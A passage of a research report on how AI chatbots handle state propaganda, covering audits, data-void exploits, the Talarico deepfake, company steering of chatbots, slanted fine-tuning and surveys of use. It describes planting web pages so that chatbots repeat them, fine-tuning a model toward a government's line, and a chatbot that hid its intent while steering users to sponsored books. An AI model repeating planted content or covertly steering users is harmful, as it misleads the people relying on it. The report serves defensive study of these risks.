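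Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts in 2025, chose obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In April 2025 they ran their own test of four chatbots, asking 13 questions several times each from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8 percent) linked to a Pravda site, but only four of them used the link to support disinformation.

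Thirteen questions are too few to establish how often chatbots repeat propaganda, but where the links appeared is more informative. Nearly all the Pravda links came in answers to very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories on topics reputable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the chatbots cited Pravda because they found nothing better, a situation researchers call a data void. If grooming had worked, Pravda links should also have appeared in answers about widely reported claims.

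Data voids are less alarming than grooming in one way, because most people ask about topics that newspapers cover, but they take far fewer resources to exploit. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) set up 56 data voids, published a single page for each, and put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Content from the planted page or a link to it appeared in 31 percent of the answers. The share was 42 percent excluding pages on new sites that search engines had to discover unaided. Sceptical wording in the question helped only slightly.

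Only 27 percent of the answers that drew on a planted page warned the user about it, so about a fifth of all the answers contained planted content with no warning. These rates apply to people who already have the operator's phrase in mind, for instance because someone in a parents' forum told them to look up a supplement with an invented name. An operator still has to get people to ask, but once they do, a single page can get planted content into the answers, which millions of articles may not do.

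Good journalism makes data voids rarer, but news sites often block chatbots from reading it, while state media rarely block them. In a survey cited by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, 71 percent of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles.

### Two audits that seem to disagree

The FDD's audit, *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026), found that 57 percent of answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini cited state-aligned propaganda. A few months later, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, produced with NewsGuard, reported a much more encouraging result, with chatbots correctly debunking false stories about three-quarters of the time.

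Siskind asked about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan in October and November 2025. About a third were neutral, and the rest were loaded towards one side. Every prompt ended with "Cite your sources." Siskind counted which outlets the answers cited, but did not score whether the answers were true.

The total depends heavily on what counts as state-aligned. FDD's regional experts classified the outlets by hand and included Al Jazeera, because Qatar's government mostly funds it and the ruling family runs it. Al Jazeera appeared in 52 percent of the answers, so treating it as an ordinary news organisation could make the total much lower. Pravda and the Russian state agency TASS appeared in 20 percent of the answers to neutral questions about Ukraine. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found a similar rate when it put 300 prompts in five languages to four chatbots. The Insider's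 *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* reports that nearly one in five of the answers referred to Russian state-controlled outlets. Some of these outlets are under EU sanctions, and Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) shows that researchers were still finding such citations in July 2026.

NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories that had spread since December 2025. They asked two questions about each story, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. For example, Kremlin-aligned accounts had claimed that Ukraine shelled a historic monastery that Russia had hit. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed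 it, all six chatbots pointed out that the premise was wrong.

The two audits can score the same answer differently. If a chatbot explains that Russian state media falsely blamed Ukraine for the monastery and links to the article as evidence, Siskind's method counts the answer as citing propaganda, while NPR's counts it as a correction.

| Audit | Questions | What counted against the chatbot | Share of answers |
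|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2024 (reported by Axios) | 57 prompts about one man's fake news sites | Repeating the false story | 32% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, mostly about obscure claims | Supporting the false claim | 5% |
| ISD (reported by The Insider) | 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine | Referring to a Russian state-controlled outlet | Nearly 20% |
| Siskind | About 180 questions about three conflicts | Citing any state-aligned outlet, including Al Jazeera | 57% |
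| NPR | 30 questions about 15 recent false stories | Failing to debunk the story fully | About 25% |

NPR's measure is more useful for somebody who reads only the answer. Siskind accepts that the answers were often more balanced than their sources, but worries about users who click through to check. ChatGPT wrote, for instance, that Israel controlled more than half of Gaza, while the two pages it linked to gave figures of 70 and 81 percent. Citations also bring the outlets readers and some respectability.

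NPR also ran the same questions through four search engines, which people might otherwise have used. For this comparison, it counted a chatbot as failing only if it did nothing to challenge the story, and a search engine only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories and Bing's mostly did not, although Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions.

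This is good news for public access to AI, with some reservations. The summaries reach people who never chose to consult an AI, and Google's users cannot turn them off. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use, which is probably true, but people who have just met a false story are the ones an operator cares about. All the questions were in English, and the results might be worse in Chinese, since Waight and colleagues found chatbots more favourable to China's government in that language. NewsGuard had already fact-checked each story, and many of the stories were weeks or months old, so a new rumour would be a harder test.

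### The Talarico video

James Talarico was the Democratic candidate in a close US Senate race in Texas. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began, a video appeared in which a supposed former student falsely accused him of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video was probably AI-generated, and more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The research company Graphika linked the video to Storm-1516, the Russian network that plants fake stories.

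The Council on Foreign Relations reports that almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked several AI tools about abuse accusations against Talarico. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both repeated the invented story. The AI summary in Google's search results also repeated it, and cited pages that did not mention the accusations.

A rebuttal was only just becoming available. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) appeared on October 21 and reported that the real man whose name the video used denied being the person in it. The chatbots may have had only copies of the accusation to read. X users typically ask Grok about a post six hours after it appears, so many questions about a planted story will arrive before the first fact-check. A faster or more capable model would not fix this, because a reporter first has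 to call the people involved.

A chatbot can still give a useful answer at that stage by identifying where a claim comes from. When asked in NPR's test how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. A similar answer about Talarico would have noted that the accusation rested on one unverified video from one account. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article and used to direct the US intelligence office that tracks foreign influence, wants AI companies to make their chatbots flag poorly sourced claims, especially near elections.

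Nobody has published how many Texans asked a chatbot about the video, so the harm is unknown. The case does show that *e*, the share of an operation's effect that a tool cancels for each user, can be negative. Suppose a false post raises a reader's belief by 1 point, a correction removes 1.4 points (the ratio from Costello and colleagues' first experiment), and a chatbot that repeats the claim adds another point. If the chatbot corrects the claim three-quarters of the time, as in NPR's test, asking it lowers belief by 0.8 points on average. At 42 percent, asking makes no difference on average, and below that, asking raises belief. The average chatbot was well above 42 percent in July, but Gemini and Copilot were below it for Talarico's voters on the morning of October 21.

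### Steering by the company

A company can slant its own chatbot much faster than a state can slant the web. Waight and colleagues mention two American cases. xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot, Grok, had steered replies towards a particular political topic. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones. Neither case shows that the company wanted to mislead anyone, and both came to light because the results were so odd.

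A subtler change could last longer. In Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment, a chatbot that hid its intent steered people towards sponsored books, and few of them noticed its bias. Strong political views would be harder to shift than a choice of book. But a company with hundreds of millions of users does not need a large effect per conversation. It also does not need fake accounts, because people come to the chatbot themselves.

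Audits are a weak check on what public chatbots repeat, since hosted chatbots change while researchers are testing them. OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 during Siskind's six weeks of data collection, and Claude began to answer some questions from "general knowledge" without naming sources. After NPR told Microsoft which questions Bing had failed, those questions stopped producing AI summaries. That protects people who ask those exact questions, but it is little evidence of how Bing will handle the next false story. An auditor who downloads an open-weight model can test the same file next year, and anyone else can repeat the test.

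### What retraining can change

Open weights also let outsiders change a slant they find, as Perplexity did when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. People with access only to DeepSeek's own chatbot could not have made this change themselves and would have had to wait for a Chinese company to defy its government.

The same method can also slant a model. Waight and colleagues made Llama 2 more favourable to the Chinese government with only 6,400 articles, and a small propaganda outfit could do the same. An ordinary user choosing between two altered copies of a model cannot tell the cleaned-up one from the slanted one.

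A maker's good intentions are not a reliable guide to how well a model resists propaganda either. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared four open models that started from the same base and were further trained for different language communities. Each model was asked in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten contested subjects from the war, including Crimea and the killings at Bucha. In Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainians was the weakest at resisting Russian disinformation, and the model adapted for Russian speakers rejected it most firmly. With only one model of each kind, this could be a quirk of those models. Still, it is a warning for LeCun's plan to have institutions around the world adapt a shared model to their needs, because a university could release a national assistant without testing it in the language of the propaganda its users read.

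A more thorough approach is to control the training data from the start. *TildeOpen LLM* reports removing web addresses under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from the data in every language. It also reports filtering Russian-language pages by topic, reasoning that the Russian-language web overrepresents the state's view on some subjects because Russian law suppresses the alternatives. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers cannot easily remove such influences from a finished model without making it worse. If so, those who can afford to train a model from scratch are best placed to keep these influences out, and retraining someone else's model is second best.

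Filtering a model's training data does not help once the model searches the web, where it will find the same planted pages that other models find. Somebody who runs their own assistant can tell it to ignore a list of sites, which a company's chatbot may not allow. They would have to decide whether Al Jazeera belongs on the list, and could not rely on the AI to do the sorting. When FDD researchers asked Claude to pick out the state-aligned outlets in their data, it missed Press TV, which the Iranian state owns.

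## Surveys and interviews on who uses these tools

An audit can measure how good a chatbot's answers are, but those answers only help people who ask for them. Surveys are the main evidence on how many people ask. Roughly half of the people in rich countries now use AI, and about one person in eleven would use it to check a doubtful claim.

### From access to checking

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that the share of people in six countries who had ever used a standalone AI tool such as ChatGPT rose from 40 percent in 2024 to 61 percent in 2025. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, found that 49 percent used chatbots. The figures are much lower for narrower questions.

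| What people said | Share | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| They have used a standalone AI tool at least once | 61% | Six countries, 2025 |
| They use chatbots | 49% | United States, February 2026 |
| They use chatbots to get news | 13% | United States, February 2026 |
| They used a chatbot for news in the past week | 10% | 48 countries and territories, 2026 |
| They would usually go to a chatbot to check news they suspected was false | 9% | International survey, 2025 |
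| They turn to a chatbot first when news breaks | 1% | United States, December 2025 |

The 10 percent comes from the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), and was 7 percent a year earlier. The breaking-news figure is from Pew Research Center's *Where do Americans turn first for information about breaking news?*

For the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* (2025), 97,055 people said where they would usually go if they wanted to check something important online that they suspected was false. They could pick several answers. Trusted news outlets came first with 38 percent, followed by official sources (35), search engines (33) and fact-checking sites (25). Chatbots came last of the nine options, with 9 percent. That figure is the closest any of these surveys comes to *u*, the share of people who use a tool for the purpose in question.

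Because the survey covered people with and without access to AI, the 9 percent already combines *r* and *u*. If a chatbot's answer cancels half of a false claim's effect, 1 − *rue* is about 0.955, and an operator who gains 5 percent from the same technology makes up the loss. The invented figures at the start of this report, which seemed generous, gave 0.91. Even 0.955 assumes that people suspect every false claim and check every one they suspect. If they suspected only half, nearly 98 percent of the effect would remain.

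Chatbot use has grown since that survey, so the share may now be higher. People who never open a chatbot also encounter AI through search engines. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60 percent of Americans read the AI summaries above search results. In the Pew Research Center survey on breaking news, 28 percent said they turned first to a search engine. But according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), Google disables the summaries for some searches, particularly on breaking news. That spares people some bad answers, but the summary may be missing when a rumour is new.

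### Age, education and country

In the American survey, 66 percent of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23 percent of those aged 65 and over. In the 2025 international survey, 13 percent of under-35s named a chatbot as a way to check information, compared with 7 percent of older respondents.

People with little formal schooling were about as likely as the highly educated to say they would check a claim with a chatbot (9 against 10 percent), but much less likely to say they would use a trusted news outlet (29 against 46 percent) or a fact-checking site (19 against 30 percent). This is the most encouraging survey result for the idea that AI spreads the means of defence widely, because chatbots seem to appeal about equally to both groups, while newspapers and fact-checkers reach people with little schooling less well. Income still makes a difference, at least in the United States,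 where 41 percent of lower-income adults and 66 percent of upper-income adults use chatbots.

Weekly use of chatbots for news ranges from 4 percent in Britain, the lowest figure in the 2026 survey, to more than 10 percent in several countries. It doubled in a year to 12 percent in Greece and 14 percent in South Korea, but did not grow in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. A third of those who use chatbots for news, or about 3 percent of all respondents, ask them to assess whether a source is reliable. That use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is under pressure, and in Hungary and Romania, where few people trust the news. People may therefore want this help most where the local media are least trustworthy.

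Twenty percent of people trust the news they get from AI chatbots, compared with 37 percent who trust news in general. Trust in chatbot news is 44 percent among chatbot users and 17 percent among non-users. A survey taken at one time can't show whether trust leads people to use chatbots or use leads them to trust. If use builds trust, as it did for the Beijing students who came to trust foreign outlets after reading them, a few good experiences might bring in many more users.

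Many non-users stay away for other reasons, though. Six in ten Americans who don't use chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason, and about seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Pew Research Center reports that 45 percent said a major reason was that they didn't trust the answers to be accurate. More accurate models might win over some of that 45 percent, but they would do little to attract people who aren't interested.

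More trust isn't always good, either. In Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, a third of people who got news from chatbots found it hard to tell what was true in that news, and 42 percent weren't sure whether it was hard or easy.

### What people say they do

In *Americans’ Complicated Relationship With News*, Eddy, Lipka and colleagues (2026) found that 82 percent of Americans said they at least sometimes "do their own research" to check a news story. While 79 percent were at least somewhat confident that they would know how to check one, only 25 percent had that confidence in other people, which suggests that people underrate others' ability or that many overrate their own.

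For 84 percent of Americans, the phrase includes comparing sources, and for 70 percent it includes questioning what major news organisations report. Someone who questions those reports could easily end up on an influence operator's website.

People tend to exaggerate habits they think well of, as the Reuters Institute warns about its own figures. They can also understate their use of AI because they don't always notice that a machine wrote the summary they are reading. Totals also depend on which answers are counted. In Pew's August 2025 survey, 9 percent of Americans got news from chatbots at least sometimes, or 25 percent including those who did so "rarely".

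Use was low when researchers counted behaviour instead of asking about it, as with the Beijing students' free VPNs and the questions to Grok on X. Surveys are better at comparing groups than at measuring overall use, provided that the groups exaggerate by similar amounts. The age gap in chatbot use, for example, is much too large for exaggeration to explain. Surveys cannot show whether checking a claim made anyone's beliefs more accurate.

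### Who is exposed

People who already follow the news closely are overrepresented among those who use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute classes 22 percent of its respondents as "news lovers", who read a lot and use many outlets, but they make up 38 percent of the people who use chatbots for news. Many of them would presumably have found a correction without a chatbot. In the 2025 survey, a fifth of respondents could not place themselves politically. Of these, 29 percent did not know where they would check a claim, and only 5 percent named a chatbot.

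Young people are a partial exception. More than half of 18- to 24-year-olds now get their news mainly from social media, video networks and chatbots, so they see the fake accounts and are also the most likely to have a chatbot available. An operation that works through television or radio, like the one in the Central African Republic, reaches people who mostly don't use these tools.

None of these surveys asked the same people both which operations they had seen and which claims they had checked, so the overlap between exposure and checking is a guess based on age and habits. Phone logs donated by volunteers could measure it.

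### Interviews in Taiwan and India

Surveys of the public leave out the people who fight propaganda for a living. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on 64 hours of interviews with 72 people, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India. (The DC Weekly study has the same title but different authors.) The researchers were in Taiwan around its January 2024 election and in India in June 2024, just after its elections. They interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and other "defenders" in both places, and in India they also interviewed influencers, political consultants and advertisers who made the content.

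The defenders had prepared for deepfakes but saw few. Indian creators often made their AI images obviously artificial, partly because they feared defamation cases. One consultant made a candidate's picture deliberately cartoonish and thought it still delivered its message. Other campaigns used AI openly or with the candidate's permission, for example to dub speeches into other languages. Daepp and colleagues think the word "deepfake" led defenders to focus on detection tools rather than more common uses of AI.

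One use was to make the same message look as if many people had written it. An influencer said ChatGPT gave captions more variety than a hired writer would, which kept fact-checkers from noticing a paid campaign. Indian operators still paid people to post because labour was cheap. In Taiwan, defenders worried more about floods of posts that crowded out other topics than about any single lie. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, called this "a denial of service on the democratic language".

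Daepp and colleagues argue that operators from outside a country gain the most from AI. Local people already write the language well, and local influencers can lose their income or go to court if they are caught lying. Foreign operators with disposable accounts don't face those risks, but they used to struggle with the language. Taiwanese defenders could often spot mainland Chinese operations by mistakes in converting simplified characters to traditional ones, a clue that AI removes. The founder of one Taiwanese forum noticed accounts that argued fluently there and in English on American sites at the same time, faster than real Taiwanese users could have translated.

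The argument is plausible, but it rests on what defenders observed. Daepp and colleagues interviewed no foreign operators, and in Taiwan they interviewed no creators at all. Their fieldwork is also more than two years old. The takedown reports support the claim about languages, but cheap translation only lets an operator publish in a new country's language. It doesn't provide an audience there, as the French advertising agency's fake news sites showed. Operators in Beijing could also get their translations from Chinese models, so *g* should not include all of this gain.

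Technologists described getting around safeguards by running open-weight models on their own machines. Indian fact-checkers saw fewer voice clones made with ElevenLabs' software after the company began charging $1 a month. The fee was trivial, but it tied each user to a payment account, a check that companies can impose on hosted tools but not on downloaded ones.

### Fact-checkers' money and staff

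Defenders could also gain from cheap translation and production, but they have to be able to pay for the other work involved. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) draws on 141 organisations in 71 countries, most of them nonprofits. Three-quarters had budgets under $500,000, and 62 percent had ten or fewer full-time staff. By comparison, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 employees around 2016. In 2025, 38 percent of the fact-checking organisations cut staff and 23 percent added staff. Sixty-seven percent described their finances as vulnerable, and another 9 percent said they were in crisis.

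Much of the trouble comes from relying on a few funders. Meta's fact-checking programme supplied an average of 46 percent of these organisations' revenue in 2024 and 34 percent in 2025, when Meta ended the programme in the United States. The closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, cut media funding in many poorer countries. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June, more than twice as many as ten years earlier, but more than 30 stopped in 2025 and only 10 started. The network's survey reached only organisations that were still running, so it probably understates the damage.

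Fact-checkers have adopted AI much faster than the public has adopted AI fact-checking. Just over half have built it into their work, and the share who don't use it at all fell from 20 to 5 percent in a year. They use it mainly for research (77 percent) and translation (56 percent). The share publishing in more than one language rose from 53 to 61 percent, and more than half tried or expanded short videos, a format that few of the defenders in Taiwan and India had used. But the share of organisations covering each subject fell, including a drop from 75 to 56 percent for climate science. Coverage might have fallen further without AI, but the survey cannot show that.

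Better models would solve a secondary problem for these groups. When asked about their biggest challenges, 89 percent of the groups named money, 37 percent staffing or expertise, and 31 percent access to technology. Among the obstacles to using AI, 49 percent named its cost and 37 percent its poor support for languages other than English. Open-weight models could help with both obstacles if somebody pays to adapt them to those languages.

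The chatbots people use also depend on fact-checking, because they do worst when they find no reliable page to draw on. Most major news sites block AI crawlers, but 63 percent of the fact-checking organisations let them in. Only 3 percent have a formal agreement with an AI company, so few can expect chatbot makers to replace Meta's funding when it ends.
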